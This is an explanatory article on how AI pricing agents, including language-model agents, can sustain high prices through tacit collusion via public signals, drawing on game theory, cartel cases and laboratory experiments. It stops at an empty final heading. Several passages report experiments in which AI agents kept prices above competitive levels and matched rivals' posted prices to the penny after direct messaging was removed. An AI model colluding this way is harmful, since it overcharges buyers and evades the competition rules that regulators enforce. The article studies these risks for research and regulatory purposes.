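# Public signals and tacit collusion among AI pricing agents

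## What pricing agents, tacit collusion and public signals are

A pricing agent is software that sets a seller's prices without a person approving each one. Hotels and airlines have used simpler pricing programs for decades, and online marketplaces have since brought them to small sellers. Newer agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, so a seller can instruct them in ordinary words. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have adopted generative AI tools for pricing.

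When rival sellers all let AI agents set their prices, the agents may end up keeping prices high together, at the buyers' expense. They may be able to do this through information everyone can see, even if they can't message each other. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes experiments in which agents colluded by matching prices to the penny on a public listings board, even after the experimenters had removed every direct communication channel.

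### One round of a pricing agent

Fish and colleagues built an experimental design that later experimenters have copied. A run lasts 300 rounds, and in each round every agent sets one price without knowing what the others will charge. Before each round, a program assembles a prompt for each agent. The prompt opens with the goal, which is to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", followed by the cost of a unit and a warning against prices above a certain ceiling. It then gives the market history for the last 100 rounds, including all sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profit. It also includes the agent's "plans and insights", which are notes the agent wrote in the previous round. The prompt ends with a request for some reasoning, new notes and a price.

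The agents need notes because a language model keeps no memory from one call to the next. Whatever an agent worked out in round 40 is gone by round 41 unless it wrote it down. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use the same cycle with only 30 rounds of history and notes of at most 60 words.

The text contains no formula for demand, so an agent has to infer from its own sales how buyers react to prices. It gives no indication that the competitor is also software, and it doesn't mention retaliating against price cuts or avoiding price wars. Agents cannot read each other's notes, and an agent can affect its rival only through the price it sets.

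Suppose two such agents both charged 1.80 last round and sold about 41 units each, and one now drops its price to 1.60. The other agent's next text shows that its sales fell to 27 units and its profit fell by a third, and it also lists the rival's new price. That agent can match the cut, hold its price or go lower still, and its choice will appear in the rival's history one round later. The agents therefore exchange information through their prices, even when nobody designed those prices as messages.

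### The test market and its two benchmarks

The sales figures in that example come from a formula that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) chose in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* to test Q-learning, an older kind of pricing software. Q-learning finds profitable prices by trial and error, and it took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on prices. Fish and colleagues kept the market and replaced the software. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, calls this market the "workhorse environment" of the literature.

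Two sellers offer similar but not identical products, and each unit costs 1 to supply. Demand is of the "logit" type. In words, each buyer picks one of the two products or buys nothing, and the share of buyers making each choice shifts smoothly as prices change. A seller who charges a cent more than the rival loses a few customers and keeps the rest, because some people like that product better. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) contrasts this with the all-or-nothing demand of the simplest textbook model, where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. With 100 potential buyers and prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller's sales are:

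q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / ( e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 )

The 2 stands for the quality of the products. The 0.25 measures how different the products are; the smaller this number, the more readily buyers switch to the cheaper one. The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing.

Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. The monopoly price maximises the sellers' joint profit, so it is what one owner of both firms would charge. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives both. If s is the fraction of all potential buyers that each seller serves, the competitive price solves

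p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − s)

and the monopoly price solves

p = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − 2s).

The difference between the two equations explains why sellers charge more when they collude than when they compete. A competing seller that raises its price loses some buyers to its rival and others who decide not to buy. A joint owner of both products loses only the second group, since buyers who switch to the other product are still its customers. The first equation gives a competitive price of about 1.473, and the second gives a monopoly price of about 1.925. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that the monopoly price is finite only because buyers can choose to buy nothing.

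Putting these prices back into the sales formula shows what is at stake for each side.

| Prices | Units sold by each seller | Profit of each seller | Buyers who buy nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 | 47.1 | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 36.5 | 33.7 | 27.0 |
| One cuts to 1.66, the other stays at 1.925 | 62.2 and 21.7 | 41.2 and 20.1 | 16.1 |

When both sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, each seller's profit rises by half, and more than a fifth of all potential buyers stop buying. But the monopoly price is unstable, because a seller who expects the other to stay at 1.925 earns the most in that round by cutting its price to about 1.66. It then earns 7.5 more than it would at the monopoly price, and its rival earns less than it would under competition.

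Experimenters report results on a price index, a scale on which 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

price index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

In the baseline runs of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), for instance, the average price was 1.646, which gives an index of 0.38. The index does not depend on the currency. Fish and colleagues multiplied costs and benchmarks by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case a language model reacts to the size of a number, and the results still fit on one scale. An index above 1 means that prices are above the monopoly level, which hurts sellers as well as buyers, so some researchers also report a profit index built the same way.

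This setting favors collusion because the two sellers are identical, demand is steady and each seller has a perfect view of the other's past prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* suggests that software which fails to collude here would be even less likely to do so in a market where supply and demand fluctuate. High prices in the test market are weaker evidence about real markets, because software that colludes here might not collude there. Computing the index also requires exact knowledge of costs and demand, which an experimenter has but a competition authority studying a real market must estimate.

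### Collusion, tacit and explicit, and prices that are merely high

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive price. Collusion is one possible cause. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion by the strategies behind the prices: firms collude when they reward each other for keeping prices up and punish whoever departs from them. His simplest example is a rule that starts at a high price, stays there as long as everyone else does, and falls to the competitive price once anyone has undercut. In the test market, a seller facing a rival with that rule can gain 7.5 in the current round by cutting its price, but it then earns about 11 less in every later round. If it values later profits enough, it keeps its price high, and an outsider sees two stable high prices and no punishment.

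Explicit collusion is coordination through an agreement, which sellers usually reach by talking. In tacit collusion there is no agreement, and prices stay high because each seller expects a price cut to be punished. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, gives the example of two sellers who independently decide to answer any price cut with a deeper temporary one. Once both know this, neither may have a reason to cut. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) bases the same distinction on whether sellers use a side channel, which makes the collusion explicit, or only public market information, which makes it tacit. The prices and the threats behind them can be identical in both cases, even though the sellers reach them differently.

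Legality depends on that difference. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. Neither provision forbids high prices as such.

Many high prices involve no collusion of either kind. A government may impose a price floor, or costs may rise for everyone at once. Harrington notes that when crude oil prices rise, all petrol stations raise their prices by about the same amount at about the same time, which looks much like one station inviting the others to follow. Pricing software can also set high prices by mistake. Calvano and colleagues stress that collusion is "not simply a synonym of high prices". They point to an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which learning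 programs held back output and so kept prices up. The effect was even larger when the programs had no memory and no concern for the future, and a program without memory cannot punish a rival. Tran and Yu found a starker case in a small language model that had not been trained for the task. Its price index was about 13, it did not respond to its rival's price at all, and it earned roughly an eighth of the competitive profit.

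This distinction matters because sellers lose money when their software misjudges demand, which gives them good reason to replace it. They have no such reason when they profit from collusion, so pressure for lower prices has to come from outside.

### Who can read a signal, and what it carries

Tacit collusion requires sellers to form expectations about one another from whatever they can observe. The channels through which they observe each other differ in what information they carry and who can read it. Sellers can read both public and private channels, but outsiders can read only the public ones.

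Current prices, shown on shelves, websites and listing boards, are the most basic public signal. Customers can hold a seller to its posted price, so using a price increase to invite rivals to raise theirs is costly. The seller loses sales until the others follow.

An announcement of a future price, such as a rise that takes effect next month, reaches the same readers at a much lower cost. No customer pays the new price yet, and the seller can often withdraw the rise before it takes effect if rivals do not announce similar ones. The easier an announcement is to withdraw, the closer it is to what economists call cheap talk, a message that costs nothing to send and binds no one.

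Statements about strategy are further removed from anything a customer could buy. Executives make them in interviews and on earnings calls, where listed companies discuss their results with investors. The Capitol Forum's *Coordination Out Loud*, a study of company transcripts, sorts them into several types, including statements that a firm's own conduct depends on what a rival does, forecasts of how rivals or the industry will behave, and recommendations for the whole industry. Investors may have a legitimate interest in these statements, but competitors are interested in them too.

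Private messages can contain anything, including a price floor, a division of customers or a threat. Harrington's *Collusion in Plain Sight* calls direct communication the most effective way for firms to reach a common understanding. It is also the most dangerous, because prosecution is almost certain if the evidence comes to light. Competition authorities are used to looking for private communication. *Public Communication and Collusion* (Duso, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) observes that the usual statistical screens for suspicious markets assume a secret agreement, although firms can also coordinate through public announcements.

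An authority or a marketplace operator can close a private channel between sellers without taking anything from buyers, but posted prices inform buyers and rivals at once. Two petrol stations at a remote crossroads can read each other's signs, and so can every driver who passes. Sellers can see even more online. Calvano and colleagues note that Amazon lets sellers retrieve the current and past prices of any product with a simple query. *Signaling and Agreement in Antitrust Law* describes implicit signals of this sort as actions with an ordinary, often benign meaning for the general audience and a special one for rivals. A ban on posting prices would remove the signal to rivals, but it would also stop buyers from comparing offers, so sellers would have less to fear from raising prices. Showing prices only to customers would not help much either, because a rival's software can browse a shop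 as easily as any customer can.

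## What repeated-game theory says about removing a channel

Economists study collusion with repeated games, in which the same sellers meet every round and can base their prices on what happened in earlier rounds. Economists can use these models to work out what sellers must know about each other to keep prices high, and therefore how much they lose when a regulator or marketplace operator closes a channel, which in some cases is very little.

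### The trigger condition

In 1971 the economist James Friedman analysed the rule described above, known as a grim trigger strategy, in which a single price cut brings the competitive price back for good. A seller whose rival follows this rule can earn the collusive profit π_c in every round, or it can undercut and earn a larger profit π_d once, then the competitive profit π_n in every later round.

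The choice depends on the seller's discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that states how much a unit of profit in the next round is worth now. With δ = 0.95, the seller values it at 95% of a unit today. Keeping the price high is at least as good as undercutting if

π_c / (1 − δ) ≥ π_d + δ × π_n / (1 − δ),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_n).

The threshold discount factor for the monopoly price in the test market is (0.4117 − 0.3375) / (0.4117 − 0.2229), or about 0.39, with profits stated per potential buyer. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) prove for a simpler market that the threshold rises with the price the sellers aim for, because a price cut wins more customers when the rival's price is higher. The same is true in the test market, where a discount factor of 0.17 is enough to sustain a price of 1.70, about halfway between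 the two benchmarks.

So far we have assumed that the rival notices a price cut at once and responds in the next round. If the rival notices only after L rounds, the undercutting seller earns π_d for L rounds before the punishment starts. The condition becomes δ^L ≥ (π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_n), so the new threshold for δ is the old one raised to the power 1/L.

| Price the sellers aim for | Threshold if a cut is noticed after 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 12 rounds | Longest lag that sellers with δ = 0.95 can tolerate |
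|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 18 rounds |
| 1.70 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 34 rounds |

The last column uses the discount factor from Calvano and colleagues' experiments. When detection is slower, sellers must be more patient to sustain a given price, but they can also collude at a lower one, so a delay may reduce the price without ending the collusion.

Keppo and colleagues also consider a rival that may miss a cut altogether. If it notices each cut with probability ρ, the threshold is

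(π_d − π_c) / (π_d − π_c + ρ × (π_c − π_n)).

With the test market's profits, the minimum discount factor needed to sustain the monopoly price is 0.56 when the rival detects half of all price cuts and 0.87 when it detects a tenth. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could sustain the monopoly price even if each detected only 4% of the other's price cuts.

Real firms may be even more patient. For a firm that discounts future profit at 10% a year and expects the market to last, undercutting the monopoly price would be profitable only if the rival took almost ten years to notice. The chance that a product disappears or a rival leaves the market lowers that figure, but delay alone looks like a weak remedy.

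However, the calculation relies on strong assumptions that both sellers punish forever, never mistake a week of poor sales for a rival's price cut, and already know that the price to defend is 1.925. A channel can help sellers who lack these advantages choose a price, detect cuts, and interpret what they see so that they start and stop punishing together. Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, quote an OECD warning that treats choosing and detecting separately. It says that information exchange can offer firms "points of coordination or focal points" and can also let them "monitor adherence" to a collusive arrangement. Closing a channel matters only for the things that sellers cannot do some other way.

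### Choosing a price

The trigger condition holds for many prices at once. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) summarises a family of economic results called folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient sellers in pricing games can sustain any pair of prices that gives each of them at least its competitive profit. This includes the competitive price itself. Two sellers could therefore sustain 1.925, 1.70 or 1.58, and the theorems don't determine which they will reach. If one aims for 1.90 and the other for 1.70, the first will interpret the second's lower price as cheating.

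Sellers who can talk can quickly agree on a price. Those who can't may still coordinate through what Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described as focal points. These are solutions that people converge on because they stand out and because everyone expects everyone else to notice them. Schelling asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other, and many chose Grand Central Station at noon. For sellers, a round number, last year's price or a manufacturer's recommended price can serve as a focal point. So can a rival's current price, which a seller can match without any calculation.

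Price leadership is another substitute for talk. One seller raises its price and waits to see whether the others follow. In the test market, a seller that jumps alone from the competitive price to the monopoly price sells about 13 units instead of 47, and its profit for that round falls from 22.3 to 11.8. Its rival earns 36.8, more than it would if both charged the monopoly price, so it has a reason to delay following. Once the rival follows, the leader earns 11.5 more per round than it did at the competitive price, which makes up for the loss from leading alone after one round.

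A cautious leader can lose less by raising the price in small steps. Pricing five cents above the competitive level costs about 1% of a round's profit, because profit barely changes with small moves around a seller's best price. Two sellers who reprice every day could climb this way for weeks at little risk. For sellers who print catalogues once a year, a failed attempt to lead is a serious expense, so an announcement they can withdraw is worth much more.

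Price leadership also requires an agent to act as leader. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger language model with a smaller one, the larger model held to a high price and the smaller one followed, without any messages between them. Most of the differences between agents that they tried made collusion harder, as they had expected.

### Detecting cuts when prices are hidden

George Stigler raised the problem of detecting cheating in a cartel in 1964. Members can agree on a price and then give secret discounts, so the others have to infer cheating from the customers they lose. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. According to Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007), Stigler had in mind secret prices and public quantities, while Green and Porter assumed secret quantities and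 a public market price.

In Green and Porter's model, each firm decides how much to produce. The market price falls when total output rises or demand is weak, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean that a firm overproduced. The firms hold back output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. When it drops below that level, they all return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then hold back again.

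No firm cheats in this equilibrium. Every price war begins because demand was weak, and the firms know it. They have to cut prices anyway, because a firm that expected the others to overlook a low price would overproduce and blame weak demand. The occasional price collapses therefore sustain the cartel, though an outsider may take them as signs that it keeps failing.

Aryal and colleagues point out that communication has no effect in Green and Porter's setting, because every firm already sees the same noisy price and colluding firms can earn just as much without talking. Because they all see the same price, the firms also learn in the same period that a price war has begun.

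Sellers have trouble timing punishments when each has only private evidence. Suppose two sellers cannot see each other's prices or sales. One has a bad month, suspects the other of secretly discounting, and cuts its price in response. The other, which had a normal month, then loses customers without knowing why, concludes that the first has cheated, and starts its own punishment. Neither can tell retaliation from new cheating, and they have no shared signal for when to stop.

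### What cheap talk adds

Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna studied this case in 2016. In their model, two sellers set prices, and each observes only its own sales. Sales are noisy, but they tend to rise and fall together when both sellers charge the same high price. This correlation is much weaker after one seller secretly cuts its price.

Awaya and Krishna first derive an upper bound on the profit that sellers can earn in any equilibrium without communication. If one seller cuts its price, the other's only evidence is its own sales record, so how well it can respond depends on how much the cut changes the probabilities of the records it might see. If those probabilities hardly change, its behavior can hardly change either, and the seller that cut its price keeps most of its gain. The bound is therefore lower when sales carry less information about the rival's price, and it is higher when sellers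 are more patient. Awaya and Krishna then construct an equilibrium with cheap talk in which the sellers earn more than this bound.

A hypothetical example shows how talk can achieve this. Suppose profits are the same as in the test market, but the sellers cannot see each other's prices, and demand is so erratic that each seller has either a good week or a bad week. When both charge the monopoly price, each has a bad week half the time, and their results match in 90% of weeks. If one seller cuts its price, its rival's chance of a bad week rises only from 50% to 55%, and the two sellers' results become independent.

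Without talk, a seller can do little more than punish after its own bad weeks. A price cut brings an immediate gain of 0.074 and raises the chance of punishment by 5 percentage points, so the punishment must cost the cheater at least 0.074 / 0.05, or 1.48, to deter it. But bad weeks happen half the time even when nobody cheats, so honest sellers would lose an average of 0.74 a week to undeserved punishments, more than twice the monopoly profit they were trying to protect.

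If both sellers announce at the end of each week whether it was good or bad, they can punish only when the announcements differ. Between honest sellers, that happens 10% of the time. A seller that cuts its price does not know what sort of week its rival had. Its best option is to announce "bad", which differs from the rival's announcement 45% of the time. The cut therefore raises the chance of punishment by 35 percentage points, so a punishment of 0.21 is enough to deter it. Honest sellers lose only 0.02 a week to false alarms and keep about 0.32 of a possible 0.34.

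These announcements are unverifiable and non-binding, but a seller who has kept its price high has no reason to lie, because a false report raises the chance of a mismatch from 10% to 90%. The exchange also solves the timing problem, because both sellers hear the same two announcements and know at the same moment whether to punish.

Removing a channel can limit collusion when sellers cannot see each other's prices, sales alone reveal little about those prices, and patience is limited. Under these conditions, sellers who may communicate can earn more together than sellers who may not, so a ban lowers the most they can earn, even if the banned messages were unverifiable and contained no prices. The argument loses its force when sellers are very patient, because they can gather evidence over many weeks before judging each other. The description of a follow-up project at Penn State, *Collaborative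 Research Communication Cartels and Collusion*, suggests on this basis that firms be allowed to exchange sales figures only once a year instead of every quarter.

The effect of removing a channel depends largely on how visible prices are. Aryal and colleagues argue that airlines fit the theory's conditions because they see each other's list prices but not what passengers actually pay, so executives' remarks on earnings calls could help them coordinate. The agents in Anthropic's experiments could read every rival's price on a public listings board, so they could detect a price cut just as well without messages. Losing the messages at most made it harder to choose a price, and they could solve that by matching a posted price to the penny.

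### When hiding information helps a cartel

Hiding prices could make deviations from collusion harder to detect, but some cartels have deliberately hidden information from their own members. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes several examples. Producers of isostatic graphite passed a calculator around at their meetings, and each secretly entered its own sales so that the members saw only the total. Cartels in plasterboard and copper plumbing tubes sent their data to an intermediary that returned only industry-wide figures. All of these cartels were plainly illegal already, so legal caution is unlikely to explain the secrecy.

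Sugaya and Wolitzky separate three effects of better information. It helps cartel members detect cheating, it helps the cartel fit its prices to demand, and it helps a cheater choose when and how to cheat. The third effect is their addition. They illustrate it with two sellers who must each take a cart of either ice cream or umbrellas to a park. If neither knows the weather, they can settle into bringing different goods, and each expects half of the monopoly profit. Once a forecaster tells them it will be sunny, both bring ice cream and drive down the price.

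Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem concerns cartels in which each firm sells only in its home territory. They prove that these firms need more patience to sustain the arrangement when they have better information about each other. A firm notices at once when a rival sells to its customers, and it can set its home price without knowing about conditions abroad. Detailed figures on rivals' prices and sales therefore don't help firms that keep to the agreement, but they show a firm that is thinking of breaking it which foreign market is booming and what price would just undercut the incumbent.

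Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026), found the same logic in a real bidding ring. When the ring feared defection, it kept the winner's planned bid secret from the members meant to lose. A member tempted to defect did not know how low to bid, and so might break the agreement and still lose the contract. Their model, fitted to the ring's bids, suggests that a secret and randomised winning bid may raise the firms' profits by about 56%.

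Pricing software can withhold information in a similar way. In Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, competing firms rely on a shared algorithm that observes demand or cost and discloses only what will maximise their collusive profit. The best policy is to report low values exactly and lump high ones together. When the algorithm observes demand, this keeps firms from learning when demand is at its peak and a price cut would tempt them most. Prices then become rigid and, in some conditions, exceed the monopoly price.

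The 2018 theorem shows that secrecy can help a cartel, but it assumes a divided market in which intrusion is easy to spot. In a companion result, Sugaya and Wolitzky report that full transparency is best for colluding firms that sell differentiated products, compete on price and face linear demand. Those conditions are close to ordinary online retail and, apart from the shape of the demand curve, to the test market. Hiding rivals' prices in such markets should make collusion harder, and prices did fall when Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's price from one of two language-model agents. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of collusion defend themselves by saying "We weren't sharing so much information", but the theory gives that defence little support.

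### High prices without threats

Every mechanism so far depends on punishment, which economists have usually treated as the mark of collusion. But Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that a regulator could not leave all channels open and rely only on a ban on software that retaliates.

Their result concerns no-regret algorithms, which over a long run earn an average profit at least as high as the best fixed price, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. Many learning programs meet this modest standard. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes families of such programs that provably reach the competitive outcome when they face each other. Other natural kinds of software have ended up at high prices, either because they learned tit-for-tat or because of statistical mistakes.

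Suppose seller A commits to a no-regret program, and seller B then looks for a profitable way to price against it. B may draw its price each round from a fixed lottery, ignoring what A does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if B earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers end up with a constant fraction of the monopoly profit.

A small example shows how this is possible. The cost is 0, the monopoly price is 1, and the cheaper seller gets every buyer, so ordinary competition would drive the price to about 0. B draws its price at random between 0.37 and 1, with a 0.37 / p chance of drawing more than p and a 37% chance of drawing exactly 1. A then earns 0.37 on average at any price in that range. For example, it wins 74% of the time at 0.5 and 41% of the time at 0.9. B can adjust the odds very slightly so that A earns the most near the top of the range, and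 A's program then learns to charge just under 1. B wins whenever it draws less than that, buyers pay 0.74 on average, and each seller earns 0.37.

B cannot threaten anyone because it never reacts, but A's program reacts as it learns. If B always charged a little less than A, A would lower its price too and the profits would vanish, so A's learning provides some of the deterrence that a threat would. But an auditor who read both programs would find no punishment written in either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also show that if A uses a somewhat stricter kind of learning program, neither seller would gain by switching to any other program.

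The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. The fractions in the theorems are small, and the figure of 0.74 rests on numerical evidence. The proofs also hold total demand fixed, whereas buyers in the test market can choose not to buy. The effect also depends heavily on which programs the two sellers use. When both use certain common types of no-regret program in the all-or-nothing market, prices converge to the competitive level.

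Software can also fail to compete without any strategy. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues recount an earlier finding by Hansen, Misra and Pai that two identical programs with no randomness try the same prices at the same time, so neither collects data on what it would gain by undercutting the other. Such sellers have no channel between them to remove.

### One seller who prices by hand

In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) change who is in the market while keeping the available information the same. They start with N sellers whose agents sustain the monopoly price. As before, costs are zero and all buyers go to the cheapest seller. One seller then stops using its agent and sets prices by hand. The paper models this person as a no-regret learner, on the view that people try things and roughly keep what works.

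If the person pricing by hand is a typical seller, meaning one whose profit was no higher than the median, the market price falls to on the order of (1 + ln N) / N of the monopoly price. That expression is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. In the original arrangement, a typical seller earned at most about 2/N of the total profit, and it would already have switched to hand pricing if doing so would have earned it much more. The other agents' reactions must therefore leave a hand-pricing seller with little profit. A no-regret seller can earn so little only where prices are low, because it would have learned to undercut high prices.

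When several sellers price by hand, the result holds without any assumption about who they are or what the agents are doing. With M such sellers, the market price is at most about M / e^(M−1) times the monopoly price, which is 0.74 times for two sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

Collina and colleagues also identify two cases in which the price stays close to the monopoly level. In the first, the seller who switches was the most profitable, and the price stays high because the agents may have been threatening only each other. In the second, the agents know who has switched and adapt. Language-model agents reread the market history before setting each price, so the second case may describe them better than the main theorem does. The theoretical model also assumes identical goods and no noise in demand. It gives some reason to expect collusion to be fragile in large markets that agents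 have only partly taken over, but very little reason to expect fragility in a market with two sellers.

### Announcements that work on buyers

In all of these models, a signal works by changing what rivals do. *Collusion Through Coordination of Announcements* (Harrington and Ye, 2019) explains some cartels in which the signal seems to have worked by influencing customers.

These cartels coordinated list prices or surcharges and left each member free to negotiate the final price. British cement suppliers sent their customers letters announcing increases that they rarely obtained in full. More than 40 air cargo companies coordinated a fuel surcharge but not the rest of the bill. Since a firm could honor the arrangement and still compete on discounts, one US appeals court called list prices "an awkward facilitator of price collusion". But in an internal memo from 2002, Dow Chemical, a defendant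 in a case about urethane, listed its announced price increases among "Recent Successes" and added "It's Working!!!!!!!".

In Harrington and Ye's model, each of two sellers privately knows whether its costs are likely to be low or high. Each makes a cheap-talk announcement, which could be a list price. Buyers then decide whom to approach and set the highest price they will accept. A seller that announces low costs attracts more buyers than one that announces high costs, but those buyers bargain harder. Under competition, the fear of losing buyers can keep the announcements honest. If the sellers agree to both announce high costs, neither loses buyers to the other, and the buyers who come accept higher prices.

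In this model, sellers make the same offers they would make under competition, so the whole overcharge comes from what buyers are willing to accept. Buyers know the announcements may be rigged, but they discount them only partly because costs sometimes are high. Sellers do not need to watch each other's final prices, so a rule that hid those prices from rivals would have no effect. The overcharge depends on whether buyers can find out about costs in some other way. The mechanism also requires bargaining, so it fits cement and freight much better than a shop where customers take the posted price or leave.

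The table sets out which job each kind of removal disables and what the sellers still have afterwards.

| What a regulator or operator removes | What sellers lose | What they can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages, with posted prices still visible | A quick way to choose a price and to explain a price cut | Focal prices, price leadership, direct sight of every cut |
| Private messages, where rivals' prices are also hidden | Comparing sales to detect cuts, and a common moment to start punishing | Their own sales, which support lower profits unless the sellers are very patient |
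| Announcements of future prices | A free way to propose a price, and influence over buyers who bargain | Raising the posted price itself, in small steps |
| Sight of rivals' current prices | Fast and certain detection, and a leader's audience | Their own sales, divided markets, learning programs that need no threats |
| Each firm's sales figures, with industry totals still published | Knowing which firm gained customers | The total as a shared alarm; a divided market may become easier to sustain |
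| Retaliation written into the software | Open punishment of price cuts | A fixed lottery over prices played against a rival's learning program |

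## Laboratory experiments with human sellers

Repeated-game theory can identify the prices that sellers could sustain, but it doesn't explain how sellers get from the competitive price to one of them. Harrington, Hernan-Gonzalez and Kujal (2016) ran laboratory experiments to study this in *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*. In a laboratory, economists can pay students to act as sellers and can control what each one sees and writes. Records of real cartels are less informative because they cover only the cartels that authorities caught.

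In the main experiments below, sellers see every rival's price at the end of each period, so even the "silent" condition includes a public channel. The buyers are computer programs or absent, so an announcement can affect only rivals.

### Announcements that bind nobody

Charles Holt and Douglas Davis ran an early test of price announcements in 1990 with three sellers. The sellers took turns proposing a price before each pricing decision, and the other two could only agree or disagree. Nobody had to charge the proposed price. Prices rose at first, then fell back to the level seen without announcements. In 1995, Timothy Cason found that letting each seller post one advance price made no discernible difference, and that letting sellers post as many as they liked for a minute had a weak effect that soon faded.

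Cason and Davis (1995), in *Price Communications in a Multi-Market Context*, suspected that such tests were too simple to represent airlines, which meet the same rivals on many routes. They had three sellers compete in three markets, and each seller had a cost advantage in one of them, as an airline has at its hub. The competitive price was 150, and the buyer would pay up to 300. In half of the ten sessions, sellers had two minutes each period to post and revise prices that all of them could see. The prices posted when time ran out became binding.

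Prices averaged 78 above the competitive level in sessions with announcements and 36 above it in sessions without them, or 0.52 and 0.24 on the price index. This is the strongest result for announcements among three sellers, but it comes from five sessions per condition and is significant only at the 10% level. The gap was clearest in the middle of the sessions and was no longer significant in periods 16 to 20. The university where a session took place seemed to affect prices more than whether sellers could communicate, perhaps because most students at one university already knew the trading software.

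The sellers also failed to develop what Cason and Davis call a "language of conspiracy". One participant, who had played before, had realised how much they could all earn and asked the experimenter for permission to talk to the others first. The experimenter refused. He then opened each period at 300 and dropped his price whenever the others undercut him, but they never responded to the signal and prices fell toward the competitive level. In the session with the highest prices, two sellers kept their prices high even though the third constantly undercut them and took 42% of the earnings in the last ten periods.

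### Which messages stop people cheating

Announcing a high price costs nothing, so a seller who plans to undercut has as much reason to announce one as a seller who plans to cooperate. *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014) shows how this destroys trust in a two-period game that participants play 20 times, each time with a new partner.

In the first period, two players who both choose the high price earn 60 each. If one switches to the medium price, that player earns 114 and the other loses 24. The second period represents the rest of the relationship. Each player earns 120 if both choose high, 90 if both choose medium and 30 if both choose low. Players who both choose high in both periods therefore earn 180 each. A player who cheats in the first period earns 114 + 90 = 204 if both then choose medium, but only 114 + 30 = 144 if both then choose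 low, so cheating is unprofitable only if the players expect the harshest punishment, a move to low.

Nobody could communicate in the first ten rounds, and by the tenth, 86% of participants chose the low price in the first period. Cooper and Kühn then gave different groups different ways to communicate:

| What players could send from round 11 | What happened to high prices in the first period |
|---|---|
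| Nothing | They stayed rare |
| A proposed pair of first-period prices | They rose briefly, then almost disappeared by round 20 |
| The same, plus a menu of responses to cheating | They rose briefly, then fell to 12% of choices |
| Free chat before the first period | They fell until round 17, then recovered to 72% |
| Free chat before both periods | They stayed common throughout |

With the two menus, only about half of the pairs agreed on prices, and many of those then cheated. By the last two rounds, a player who broke an agreement to charge the high price earned about 40 points more on average than one who kept it, mainly because partners were so likely to cheat too. Early optimism about announcements can fade in the same way, because each instance of cheating makes honesty less profitable in the next round.

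Players used the second menu to threaten punishment for cheating, but the punishments they chose were often too mild. In free chat before the first period, 14% of conversations contained an explicit threat to choose the low price. Receiving such a threat reduced a player's probability of cheating by 26 percentage points. Players who sent one were 40 percentage points less likely to cheat, although they may have decided on both the message and the price beforehand. Players who promised to be trustworthy were also less likely to cheat, but their promises had no clear effect on their partners.

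In theory, the second round of chat should have ruined collusion, because a cheater could talk the partner out of a costly punishment. Punishment did weaken. After being cheated, 65% of players still chose the high price in the second period, compared with 45% when there was no second chat. But victims also used the chat to scold cheaters, which Cooper and Kühn think deterred cheating at no monetary cost. Sellers who can communicate only through posted prices can threaten each other to some extent, but would find it hard to shame a cheater.

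Two more experiments suggest that the content of messages matters. In *Communication and Market Sharing*, Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) found that prices rose only slightly when sellers had "hard" information and substantially when they had "soft" information. Economists generally call information soft when others cannot verify it. In *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion*, the threat of sanctions made sellers less likely to discuss price fixing openly, and prices were lower when the talk was less explicit.

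### Conversation and the number of sellers

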